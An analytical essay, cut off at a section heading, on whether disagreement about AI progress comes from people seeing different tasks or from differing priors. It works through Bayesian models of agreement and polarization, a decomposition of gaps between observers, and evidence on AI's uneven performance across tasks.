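# Do People Disagree About AI Progress Because They See Different Tasks?

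## The dispute over AI progress and the sampling explanation

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) closely disagree about how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. One explanation, the sampling hypothesis, is that people have seen AI attempt different tasks, such as writing software, solving competition mathematics or answering everyday questions. On this view, people who have mostly seen it succeed think more highly of it than people who have mostly seen it fail, and neither group has misread what it saw. The rival explanation, the prior hypothesis, is that people started with different expectations and then interpreted much the same evidence differently.

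Two observers in April 2026 show how the sampling hypothesis could work. The first, a composite, asks the free voice assistant in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether to walk or drive to a car wash fifty metres away. The assistant recommends walking, which would leave the car at home. Videos of the assistant fumbling questions like this spread widely, and someone who knew AI mainly from them could reasonably conclude that it lacks common sense. The second is a real programmer, Martin Fowler (2026), who reported in *November Inflection* that he wrote his last lines of code in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. He has shipped plenty of software since, with AI writing the code. He singled out Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 running inside Claude Code, an agent. Agents are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. A coding agent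 can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

These two people were using different technology. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that month that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than most people would guess. When a user asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, it answered April 2024.

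### Karpathy's explanation

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who later led self-driving technology at Tesla, connected the two cases in an April 2026 post on X. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) quoted his opening claim that there is "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability", for which he gave two causes.

One is which model people use, and how recently they used it. Many people, he thought, had tried the free tier of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let that settle their opinion. A free model is whatever a company offers to people who do not pay, often an older or smaller one. A frontier model is among the most capable that any developer has released at the time, and heavy use of it costs money; Karpathy had plans of $200 a month in mind. Few consumers buy anything like that. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*,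 used card transactions covering 174 million consumers and estimated that about 2.9% of US consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. (Consumer cards would presumably miss accounts that employers buy, so more people than this use frontier models at work.)

The other cause is the kind of task people give AI. According to Karpathy, even a $200 subscriber who asks for search results, a letter or some advice would see little of the recent improvement, because most of it came in programming, mathematics and research. AI most impresses people who both pay for frontier agents and use them professionally in technical work.

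Karpathy's main explanation for why those fields improved fastest is how models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. This requires a way to judge thousands of attempts with little effort. That is easy for checkable tasks, whose results a test, a proof checker or a known answer can mark right or wrong. It is much harder for open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay or giving career advice, because no agreed test exists and people have to judge the results. In an essay that Willison (2025) excerpted, Karpathy wrote that to practise, a model must be able to start over and make many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward them. Code meets all of these conditions, but a business plan meets none of them very well, since nobody can rerun the same market a thousand times.

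His second reason is that coding is worth more to business customers than most casual uses are, so AI companies assign more people to improving it. Both reasons imply that there is less pressure to improve AI at open-ended tasks, but it can still get better at them.

The two causes in Karpathy's post are easy to confuse, and his own example shows why it's worth separating them. He used the car wash question to illustrate what free and outdated models get wrong, but stronger models got it wrong too. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, traced the question to a Mastodon user who had been told to walk by four chatbots. Jo then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question twenty times without further instructions, and it never recommended driving. In a talk quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy wondered how the state-of-the-art Opus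 4.7 could restructure a hundred-thousand-line code base and still tell him to walk.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from a larger test. They wrote 1,145 requests that resemble the car wash question, each with distracting numbers and a hidden reason why the plan cannot work. Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash avoided it 12.1% of the time. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept requests on which a strong model had failed, so these figures don't measure how often AI fails in ordinary use. They do suggest that upgrading helps, but that the choice of task matters a great deal even with a better model.

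Karpathy's change of opinion is a small piece of evidence for the sampling hypothesis. In an interview published in October 2025, he said of AI agents, "It's slop", and preferred autocomplete for most of his programming. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* contrasts this with a far more impressed statement about two months later, and guesses that the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code changed his mind. His general outlook can hardly have changed much in two months, but the tools he was trying had. Because those tools had improved, however, he was responding to a change in the world, which is different from two people disagreeing on the same day because they have seen different things.

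### The gap between experts and the public

Press accounts in April 2026 were similar. In *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) used a term Karpathy coined in 2024 for AI that does far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz that coding "is not representative of everything AI does". Axios sorted people into power users who run agents around the clock, doubters who know AI from glitchy chatbots and viral failures, and resisters who understand AI well but reject it. The resisters don't fit Karpathy's account, because more exposure to coding agents would not obviously change their minds.

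A sharper contrast had appeared by September in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which compares a mid-career manager who uses AI for searches and better emails with a data scientist at Anthropic who watches it improve all day. Both are sketches of a type, not survey findings. The article adds that staff at the large AI companies work with new models weeks before anyone else can try them, a difference that Karpathy's post leaves out. Outsiders therefore cannot check some of what those staff have seen.

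Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 73% of AI experts expect AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of US adults. The figures come from the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025), which surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who had written or presented work at AI conferences.

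The sampling hypothesis, that experts used frontier models and the public used free ones, doesn't explain this fifty-point gap well. Pew collected the answers between August and October 2024, more than a year before the coding agents that impressed Fowler and Karpathy. It also asked whether AI's effect over the next twenty years would be good or bad, not how capable AI is. In the same survey, 64% of the public but only 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. People who thought AI was a toy would not expect it to put so many others out of work. A good part of the gap must be about who will gain and who will lose from AI.

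Stanford HAI also reports results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute put 68 questions about AI's future to experts and members of the public. On questions about capability, the public's views matched the experts' in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts' forecasts of AI's 2030 score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, were 25 percentage points higher than the public's. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems.) But the public wasn't more pessimistic on every question. It gave AI a higher chance than experts did of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. The panel's averages can't show whether different task samples explain any of this, because they don't record what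 each person had seen AI do.

### Three questions under one name

Much of the confusion about AI progress comes from treating at least three questions as one: what AI can do now, how fast it is improving, and what will follow from that.

The sampling hypothesis is most likely to be right about disagreements over what AI can do now. Watching AI attempt a task gives direct evidence of its present ability, so people who see different tasks can be expected to reach different conclusions. Some of these disagreements may not be real. If the manager is talking about AI's work on emails and the data scientist about its work on software, both can be right.

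The sampling explanation can account for much of the disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but not all of it. To see improvement, a person has to watch AI do similar tasks at least twice, some time apart. Someone who tried a free chatbot once in 2025 has nothing to compare it with. A programmer who changes models every few months can make many comparisons, in a field where progress has been unusually quick. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, rose from 60 to nearly 100 percent. But judging how fast AI as a whole is improving also requires a view on how much weight coding deserves, which coding experience doesn't provide.

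The sampling hypothesis mostly does not explain disagreements about the future of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy expected artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to take about ten years. Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI with him, expected AI to surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. Neither forecast plausibly comes from having used only a free voice assistant. Altman may well see internal models that Karpathy, who has left the company, does not, so sampling could still play some part. But views about the future also depend on research obstacles, on how quickly businesses and governments adapt, and, for the resisters, on what sort of future is worth having.

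Predictions can be checked later. A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by a certain date, such as 30% by 2030, and anyone can score a forecaster who has made enough of them. Researchers often compare AI experts with superforecasters, generalists selected for their accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The comparison is useful here because the two groups have probably both seen different tasks and started with different expectations about how often dramatic change occurs.

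### The rival explanation

According to the prior hypothesis, people disagree about AI progress because they started with different expectations. Suppose two people watch the same model rebuild a code base and then fail the car wash question. One remembers earlier waves of excitement about AI that came to little, and takes the failure as a sign that the model doesn't understand what it is doing. The other has watched one weakness after another disappear, and expects the next release to fix this one too. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing". People who start far apart can respond reasonably to the same evidence, as these two do, and still disagree for a long time. Bias can also keep them apart. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI trust and AI fears* attributed the polarization it found mainly to confirmation bias, the habit of using evidence to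 support an attitude one already holds, though it studied attitudes towards AI more than estimates of its ability. Expectations may even determine which tasks people see, since someone who expects little from AI is unlikely to pay $200 a month for it. If so, a finding that heavy users of coding agents are the most impressed would fit the prior hypothesis and the sampling explanation equally well.

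### What has to be true

The sampling hypothesis is that people keep disagreeing about AI progress mainly because they see different samples of tasks. This requires four claims to be true, any one of which could be false even if the other three are true.

1. **AI performance differs greatly between tasks.** If a model that excelled at programming were about as good at everything else, it would hardly matter which tasks a person had seen.
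2. **Observers see different tasks.** Uneven performance produces no disagreement among people who all see the same mixture of successes and failures. What they see includes tasks they only hear about: Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites a Pew survey in which half of US adults had never used a chatbot, so for many people the evidence is entirely second-hand.
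3. **Observers generalize from those tasks without correcting for the ones they have not seen.** Someone who has used only a voice assistant could decline to judge coding agents. Some people do make such corrections. The computer scientist James Landay told CNN (2026) that skill at coding is no sign that AI will do as well in other professions. The hypothesis needs this kind of caution to be uncommon, or at least too weak to cancel the difference in what people have seen.
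4. **Disagreement shrinks when observers share the tasks.** Here the two explanations lead to different expectations. If people disagree because they have seen different things, then showing them the same successes and failures should bring their views closer together. If they disagree because of their priors, most of the distance should remain.

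## Task samples, priors and generalization rules defined

Besides seeing different tasks and having different expectations, people may disagree because they have different ideas about what results on one task show about another, or because they mean different things by "AI progress". Shared evidence affects each of these four causes differently.

### Four sources of disagreement

A person's task sample is the set of tasks on which they have seen or heard of AI succeeding or failing. A programmer's sample might be a thousand bug fixes and a few emails, while a manager's might be mostly emails, plus some chatbot mistakes that friends have sent her.

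A prior is what someone believed, and how firmly, before seeing the evidence. Two managers with the same experience of AI can disagree about it because one expected computers to write good emails by now and the other was astonished that they could. Firmness matters too, because someone who vaguely assumes that AI is useless may change their mind after a few good results, while someone who has collected reasons for thinking so over thirty years probably won't.

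A generalization rule is what a person infers about other tasks from success or failure on one task. One programmer might reason that anything able to reorganize a large code base could surely plan a product launch. A colleague with the same experience might take the reorganization as evidence of skill with code, but not of the ability to plan a launch. People rarely state these rules, so researchers have to infer them from experiments.

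People can also have different target mixes. A target mix is the set of tasks a person means by "AI progress", along with the weight they give each task. An economist might weight each task by the wages employers pay for it. Someone worried about AI speeding up its own development might count little besides programming and research. A target mix is part of the question rather than a belief about AI, so two people with different target mixes are answering different questions.

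### How the mix of tasks changes what people see

Suppose AI now succeeds on 90% of checkable tasks and 30% of open-ended ones, up from 50% and 25% a year ago. (These numbers and the others in the worked examples below are invented.) Four-fifths of the tasks the programmer sees are checkable, and four-fifths of those the manager sees are open-ended. Each just counts how often AI succeeds.

| | A year ago | Now | Change |
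|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable tasks | 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| Open-ended tasks | 25% | 30% | +5 points |
| The programmer's 80/20 mix | 45% | 78% | +33 points |
| The manager's 20/80 mix | 30% | 42% | +12 points |

The programmer's 78% is 0.8 × 90 plus 0.2 × 30, and the other figures for the two mixes come from the same calculation. Both people have counted correctly, but the programmer has seen AI go from failing on most tasks to succeeding on nearly four in five, while the manager has seen only a small improvement in a tool that failed on most tasks.

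The gap between their figures has also grown over the past year, from 15 points to 36, although neither has changed habits. The gap is always 0.6 (the difference in their shares of checkable tasks) times the difference between AI's success rates on the two kinds of task, which has grown from 25 to 60 points. So if the sampling hypothesis is right, disagreement should grow when AI improves unevenly and shrink when AI catches up on the kind of task it does worse at, even if people never discuss their views with each other.

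Either person could avoid the mistake by tracking success on the two kinds of task separately. If the programmer notices that AI succeeds on 90% of the checkable tasks and 30% of the open-ended ones, he can work out that a manager would see 42%. He goes wrong only if he combines the two and treats 78% as AI's success rate in general. Someone who has seen no open-ended tasks can't make this correction and has to rely on a generalization rule.

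Second-hand evidence can distort a sample further. In the model in Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti's *Learning from Shared News*, friends share some news and withhold the rest, and people infer too little from what they don't hear. This is enough to polarize beliefs, even when nobody spreads misinformation and everyone starts with the same worldview. If the manager's friends send her only the chatbot's blunders, she should treat each week without one as weak evidence that it is doing all right, but most people presumably don't.

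### The tasks people have seen and the tasks they mean

A task distribution is a set of tasks together with the share that each kind of task makes up. "They have different task distributions" can mean that two people have seen different tasks or that they are talking about different tasks. The table above fits both readings. The programmer and the manager may each be estimating how good AI is at work in general, in which case at least one of them has an unrepresentative sample. Or the programmer may be talking about programming and the manager about office work, in which case both are right.

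If they mean different tasks, the dispute is at least partly about words. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal, roughly, when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means, and partly verbal when they also disagree about something else. His opening example, from William James, is a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel are, but whether he goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

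His test is to ban the disputed term and see whether the parties still disagree about anything. When they define the term differently, he suggests giving each definition its own subscript. For example, progress₁ could be the change in AI's success rate on the 80/20 mix, and progress₂ the change on the 20/80 mix. If the programmer and the manager both accept that progress₁ was 33 points and progress₂ was 12, they may have nothing left to argue about.

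More often, I suspect, some disagreement remains. They might disagree about which of the two figures is a better guide to office jobs in five years' time, or about whether rapid progress₁ will lead to rapid progress₂. These are real disagreements that were hard to see while both people were arguing about "progress". Chalmers also points out that whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it and what they already agree about, so the same sentence about AI can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another.

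### Splitting a gap between two people

A disagreement usually has several sources. Suppose the manager is also a harsher judge than the programmer and rates AI ten points lower on each kind of task, at 80% and 20%. Her overall figure is then 32%, 46 points below his. How much of that gap comes from the mix of tasks?

Demographers had the same problem with death rates. One city can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often there, or both. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published a way of separating the two in 1955, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out and compare with later methods. Let w₁ and w₂ be the shares that a kind of task has in the two people's mixes, and let a₁ and a₂ be the success rates that they assign to it. Then, adding up over the kinds of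 task:

gap = Σ (w₁ − w₂)(a₁ + a₂)/2 + Σ (a₁ − a₂)(w₁ + w₂)/2

The first sum, the part due to mix, multiplies the difference in shares by the average of the two people's success rates. This is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 for checkable tasks and −0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15 for open-ended tasks, for a total of 36 points. The second sum, the part due to assessment, multiplies the difference in success rates by the average share. This is 0.10 × 0.5 for each kind of task, for a total of 10 points. So the mix accounts for 36 of the 46 points.

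The split came out neatly because the manager rated AI lower by the same amount on both kinds of task. Suppose instead that she rates it twenty points lower than the programmer does on checkable tasks, at 70%, and agrees with him about open-ended ones. The gap is now 40 points, and the formula assigns 30 to mix and 10 to assessment. But the effect of mix is 36 points if we use only the programmer's success rates, and 24 if we use only the manager's. The formula averages the two, which is reasonable but only a convention. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which lists the overlap separately.

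People now often call this the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder method, adding the names of two economists who published regression methods for splitting wage differences in 1973. Oaxaca himself, writing with Sierminska, objects that no single canonical method goes by that label. They say Kitagawa's version is a special case of the regression version, and that the two give the same result when the outcome is yes or no and the explanatory variables are categories. This applies to AI tasks, where the outcome is success or failure and the categories are kinds of task. Kitagawa's version also needs only the shares and the rates, so researchers could apply it without a record of every task a person has seen. Economists can do something comparable for a whole panel of forecasters by splitting the variance of the forecasts.

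However, the formula can't identify the cause of each part. The 36 points could reflect different task samples or different target mixes. The 10 points could come from priors, from stricter standards for success, or from the manager using a weaker model. Separating these causes requires asking the two people what they have seen and what they mean.

### What shared results do to different priors

To illustrate the prior hypothesis, suppose two people see exactly the same tasks and mean the same thing by success, but one is an optimist who expects AI to succeed 80% of the time and the other is a sceptic who expects 20%. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe their uncertainty about the success rate. It has two numbers, which act like counts of successes and failures the person has already seen. The optimist has Beta(8,2) and the sceptic Beta(2,8). Each updates by adding new successes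 to the first number and new failures to the second. Their best estimate of the success rate is then the first number divided by the sum of the two.

Suppose that AI succeeds on 60% of the tasks they see.

| Tasks seen together | Optimist | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

After n tasks the gap is 6/(10 + n), whatever the results. It shrinks much more slowly when people hold their priors more firmly. With Beta(80,20) and Beta(20,80), the two people start from the same estimates as before, but the gap is still 0.50 after 20 tasks and 0.20 after 200, and it takes about 2,000 tasks to fall to 0.03.

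Different samples have the opposite effect, because more data widens the gap. If the programmer and the manager start with the same noncommittal prior, Beta(1,1), and each keeps watching their own mix of tasks without sorting the tasks by kind, their estimates will be 33 points apart on average after 20 tasks and 36 points apart after 200. More data of the same kind makes each of them more certain, but their estimates never converge.

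*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys that estimated how many adults in India had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. The larger survey had a median sample of 25,000 and differed from the figures on India's vaccination portal by 37% on average. The smaller one, which used a designed sample, had a median of 2,700 respondents and differed by 14%. The extra respondents made the larger survey's estimate look more precise without making it more accurate. Similarly, a programmer who has watched AI attempt ten thousand coding tasks has a large sample, but not a representative one for judging how good AI is at office work.

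### Does lasting disagreement favour the sampling hypothesis?

There is an appealing but questionable argument that people probably disagree about AI progress because they see different samples of tasks. Its premises are that evidence shrinks differences due to priors but not those due to sampling, and that people still disagree despite a great deal of evidence about AI.

The argument has some force for questions about what AI can do now, since anyone can collect hundreds of results in a week, but very little for questions about the distant future. Nobody has seen any results from 2035, so everyone who argues about AI in that year is still in the top row of the last table, where the gap is 0.60. People can apply today's results to 2035 only by using a generalization rule, which is a view of how this year's successes carry over to later years and other tasks. So if two people have disagreed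 about the future of AI for ten years, we can infer almost nothing from that about whether sampling or priors are responsible.

Even for present ability, evidence may never accumulate as the table assumes, because developers keep replacing their models and a result from last year's model is only weak evidence about this year's. If people return to their original expectations with each release and then see twenty tasks before the next one, the optimist and the sceptic will be about 20 points apart at the end of every cycle.

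The post *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* makes the related point that standard models of rational people predict persistent disagreement about politics, including cases where people update in opposite directions. Those models have trouble explaining beliefs that move in a predictable direction. A rational person's best guess about her future opinion should equal her present opinion, because if she expected the evidence to push her upwards, she should already have moved. By that standard, someone who is astonished by every new AI model, and knows the next one will astonish him too, is harder to explain as rational than two people who keep disagreeing.

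### Why knowing what others think ought to help

The sampling hypothesis also faces a difficulty because people talk to each other. The manager may never have used a coding agent, but she has probably heard that many programmers are amazed by them. It is unclear why she doesn't treat that as evidence.

If she and the programmer were ideally rational and had the same priors, she would. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, then their posteriors are equal, even if their evidence is completely different. A posterior is the probability that someone gives to a claim after taking the evidence into account. Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

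Aumann's illustration uses a coin with an unknown bias. Two people consider every possible bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if they don't know how much the other has seen. Someone who tossed the coin four times and got three heads would also arrive at 2/3. So on hearing "2/3", the second person can't tell whether it is based on one toss or four, and may give more weight to her own tosses. The theorem implies that they will eventually agree if they keep announcing their revised numbers. But arguments about AI resemble this example, because people announce conclusions and rarely mention how many tasks they are based on.

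The proof needs several things to be true:

- Both people update by Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a probability.
- They have the same prior.
- Their posteriors are common knowledge. It isn't enough for each to know the other's number.
- They both know what kind of information the other could have received. Aumann argues that this costs nothing, because a full enough description of the world would include who learns what.

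An example of Aumann's, retold here with cards, shows why the third condition matters. A hidden card is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the question is whether it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns only whether it is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4. The card is in fact a 1. Ann's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. They still differ because, as far as Bob knows, the card might be a 3, and then Ann wouldn't know whether his number was 1/3 or 1. Suppose they now say their numbers aloud. Bob's "1/3" rules out the 4. If the card were a 3, Ann would then drop to zero, so when she repeats "1/2", Bob can rule out the 3 and he moves to 1/2 as well.

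The theorem reflects a view that Aumann attributes to John Harsanyi, that differences in people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information. This is roughly the strictest form of the sampling hypothesis, stated as a standard of rationality. Aumann thought his result might count against the view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He didn't think this was conclusive, since such people may suspect each other of systematic bias. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson write that another person's opinion sums up everything that person knows, so learning the opinion alone should remove any disagreement due to different information.

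This is a problem for a simple version of the sampling hypothesis. If two rational people have the same priors, different task samples can't sustain a disagreement once they have properly compared what they've seen. If the programmer and the manager have compared what they've seen and still disagree, something else must also be involved. She may think he is exaggerating because his employer sells AI. She may believe him about code but not think it matters for her work, or she may never have made the effort to correct for what she hasn't seen. Sampling could still have started the disagreement in any of these cases.

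### When people are unsure what the evidence means

A result that Leonard Savage stated in 1954 suggests that people who see the same unlimited evidence will end up agreeing even if their priors were very different, provided that nobody gave the truth a probability of zero and that the evidence is informative. The Beta example worked this way, but it also assumed that both people knew how the evidence was related to what they cared about.

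Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, drop that assumption. In their model the world is in one of two states, A or B, and two people watch the same endless series of signals, each either *a* or *b*. Normally *a* signals are more common in state A. But each person thinks there is a small chance that the signals are uninformative, and they disagree slightly about how common *a* signals would be if the signals were informative.

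In a numerical example, person 1 expects about 70% of the signals to be *a* in state A, and person 2 expects about 75%, each give or take a point. Their priors for state A are 1/3 and 2/3. They watch a million signals, and 70% are *a*. This matches person 1's prediction, so he becomes nearly certain of A. It matches neither of person 2's predictions (75% in state A and 25% in state B), so she concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to her prior of 2/3. If the frequency had been 75%, she would have become nearly certain of A and he would have returned to 1/3. At 60%, both would have dismissed the signals and kept their priors. With these priors, and only slight doubts about the signals, they end up at least about 1/3 apart whatever the frequency is.

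Both of them could predict this. Each is almost sure of learning the truth, and almost sure that the other won't. The doubts that cause the disagreement can be arbitrarily small, but only some kinds of doubt have this effect. In one standard family of cases, Acemoglu and colleagues find that agreement breaks down when people's uncertainty about the signals has thick tails, so that surprising frequencies remain fairly plausible, and survives when the tails are thin, as in the normal distribution.

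People sometimes trust evidence less as it accumulates, and reasonably so. In one of the paper's examples, a university president is deciding on a promotion and hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three articles in it by the candidate impress her, and five would impress her more, but two thousand would make her doubt the journal's standards. AI benchmarks can have the same effect. A model that goes from 60% to 70% on a test of office work seems to have improved. If it jumped to 100% overnight, a sceptic might suspect that the answers had leaked into its training data, while an enthusiast would see a breakthrough.

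In the paper's model, people do come to agree about future signals while still disagreeing about the state of the world. So two people could make identical forecasts of next year's benchmark scores and have entirely different views of what those scores mean for employment. Beliefs can also move close together, stay there for a long time, and then move apart again once there is enough data for small differences in interpretation to matter. An experiment that stopped after a few weeks could therefore show agreement that wouldn't have lasted.

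The survey of earlier theory in *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) suggests that this pattern is general. In the work it covers, Bayesians can polarize, but they seem to do so only when they are also uncertain about something other than the question in dispute. For AI, the obvious candidate is how strongly success on one task predicts success on another.

### How nearly the same data can lead to opposite views

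None of this required anyone to reason badly, but real people simplify. *Belief polarization in a complex world* (Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia, 2021) shows that simplifying can also keep people in disagreement. Drawing on machine learning theory, it models a person as looking for the rule that best fits past cases, where a rule gives a definite answer for every case.

Suppose the question is whether AI can draft various kinds of contract. The programmer has only seen it succeed, and the manager has only seen it fail. They share nearly all their cases, but each keeps a few extra of their own, so for every kind of contract the programmer's record is 51% successes and the manager's is 49%. If they had to give probabilities, they would be two points apart. But if they have to answer yes or no, the best-fitting answer is always yes for the programmer and always no for the manager, just as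 it was before they shared. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this happens however close to even the mixture is, as long as each person has slightly more of their own cases. More data makes the problem worse, because chance might put both people on the same side of 50% in a small sample but won't in a large one.

They acknowledge that the result depends on people holding yes-or-no beliefs, and that it is unclear how far it extends to people who think in probabilities. I expect the result to matter more for public arguments about whether AI "works" than for forecasters who give percentages.

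It also doesn't apply when people have seen entirely different things. Haghtalab and colleagues note that if one person knows only chemistry and the other only linguistics, each will adopt the other's view on the subject they don't know. A programmer who has seen only code and a manager who has seen only emails should likewise find it easy to learn from each other. It is harder when both have tried some of the same tasks and got different results, perhaps because one of them was using an older model.

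In their second model, everyone draws cases from the same source, and a rule exists that fits every case perfectly but is too complicated for anyone to use. Perhaps ten features of a task determine whether AI will succeed, and a person can keep track of only seven. When the features matter about equally, small chance differences in the cases people have seen will lead them to pick different sets of seven. One person tracks how long a task is, and another tracks whether anyone can check the answer. Haghtalab and colleagues construct an example in which two people have at least a one in four chance of disagreeing about more than a sixth of all cases, however many cases they see.

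A small, carefully chosen change in the mix of cases can remedy this by leading everyone to pick the same features, after which large samples do produce agreement. But whoever designs the change has to know how people simplify, and the method works by steering them towards simpler, less accurate rules. Using it to bring AI optimists and sceptics into agreement could leave them with a less accurate view of AI than some of them had at the start.

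### A generalization rule is a kind of prior

So far, a prior has been an expectation about one success rate. A person who thinks about both checkable and open-ended tasks needs an expectation for each, and a belief about how the two are related. Her generalization rule is her view of whether she should raise her estimate for open-ended tasks if AI turns out to be better than expected at checkable ones. She holds this view before seeing the evidence, so in a Bayesian model it is part of her prior. Similarly, in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each person has one prior about the state of the world and another about how signals depend on it.

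An example shows how much this part of the prior can matter. Two people both expect AI to succeed on half of checkable tasks and half of open-ended tasks, with a Beta(5,5) prior for each rate. The first thinks a single ability underlies both kinds of task, so the two rates must be equal, while the second thinks the rates are unrelated. They watch AI succeed on 18 of the same 20 checkable tasks, and both now estimate its success rate on checkable tasks at 77%. For open-ended tasks, the first person also estimates 77%, but the second still estimates 50%. After 200 checkable tasks with the same share of successes, their estimates for open-ended tasks are 88% and 50%, a gap of 38 points. Only results on open-ended tasks could close this gap, and only if the first person is willing to consider that the two rates might differ.

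The sampling hypothesis relies on people generalizing from the tasks they have seen. If how they generalize is part of their priors, the sampling hypothesis includes a claim about priors, and the two hypotheses overlap. We can still ask which difference between two people explains their disagreement. If the programmer and the manager both assume that all tasks are alike, but disagree because he has seen code and she has seen emails, the explanation is their different samples. Two programmers with the same experience who disagree about emails must be using different rules for generalizing.

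Old samples also blur the boundary, because they turn into priors. Someone who starts with the noncommittal Beta(1,1) and sees seven successes and one failure ends up with Beta(8,2), the same prior as the optimist. A researcher who meets the optimist later may be unable to tell whether his confidence comes from temperament or from eight tasks he saw earlier.

Showing people the same new tasks may not reveal whether they disagreed because of their samples or their priors. Suppose that the programmer has seen AI succeed on 78 of 100 tasks and the manager on 42 of 100, that both began with Beta(1,1), and that neither sorts tasks by kind. They start 35 points apart. A researcher shows them the same 20 new tasks, of which AI completes 12, and they are still 30 points apart. The whole gap came from sampling, but the researcher could easily attribute it to stubborn priors. If they had exchanged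 their full records and trusted them, both would have arrived at 60%. Convergence is also hard to interpret, because estimates based on weakly held priors change quickly too. In the earlier example, 20 shared tasks removed two-thirds of a gap that was entirely due to priors.

A researcher can learn more by asking people separately about tasks they have just seen, tasks they haven't seen, and AI progress as a whole. If everyone is given the same tasks, the four sources of disagreement should produce different patterns in these answers.

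| What people differ in | Views on the kind of task shown | Views on AI progress as a whole | What would close the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task sample | Move together, slowly if each has a lot of past experience | Move together if the shared tasks cover what each person had missed | Exchanging full records of past tasks |
| Prior | Move together, more slowly the firmer the priors | Move together on present ability, hardly at all on the distant future | More results or, for forecasts, waiting |
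| Generalization rule | Agree | Stay apart, or move further apart, if all the shared tasks are of one kind | Results on the kinds of task not yet shown |
| Target mix | Agree | Stay apart | Stating which tasks each person means, and arguing about which of them matter |

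## How unevenly AI performs across tasks

The sampling hypothesis holds only if AI is much better at some tasks than at others. People often call this unevenness the "jagged frontier", a phrase that comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some got a creative assignment to invent a product and plan its launch in 18 subtasks. Others got a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail, and that consultants could solve only by checking a spreadsheet against interviews.

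Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) reports that on the creative assignment, consultants who had GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. But on the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it.

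Someone who saw only the creative assignment would conclude that consultants should use GPT-4 as much as possible, while someone who saw only the business case would tell them to turn it off, and both would have evidence from a large randomized experiment. The consultants may not have split this way, because those whom GPT-4 misled presumably thought their wrong answers were right and could have believed that it had helped. The sampling hypothesis tends to rely on people noticing when AI fails. But on tasks whose results are hard to check, people may count failures as successes, and someone who mostly uses AI for such tasks could end up with too high an opinion of it.

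The experiment showed that both kinds of task exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current models might well solve the same case.

### The same model at physics and at freelance work

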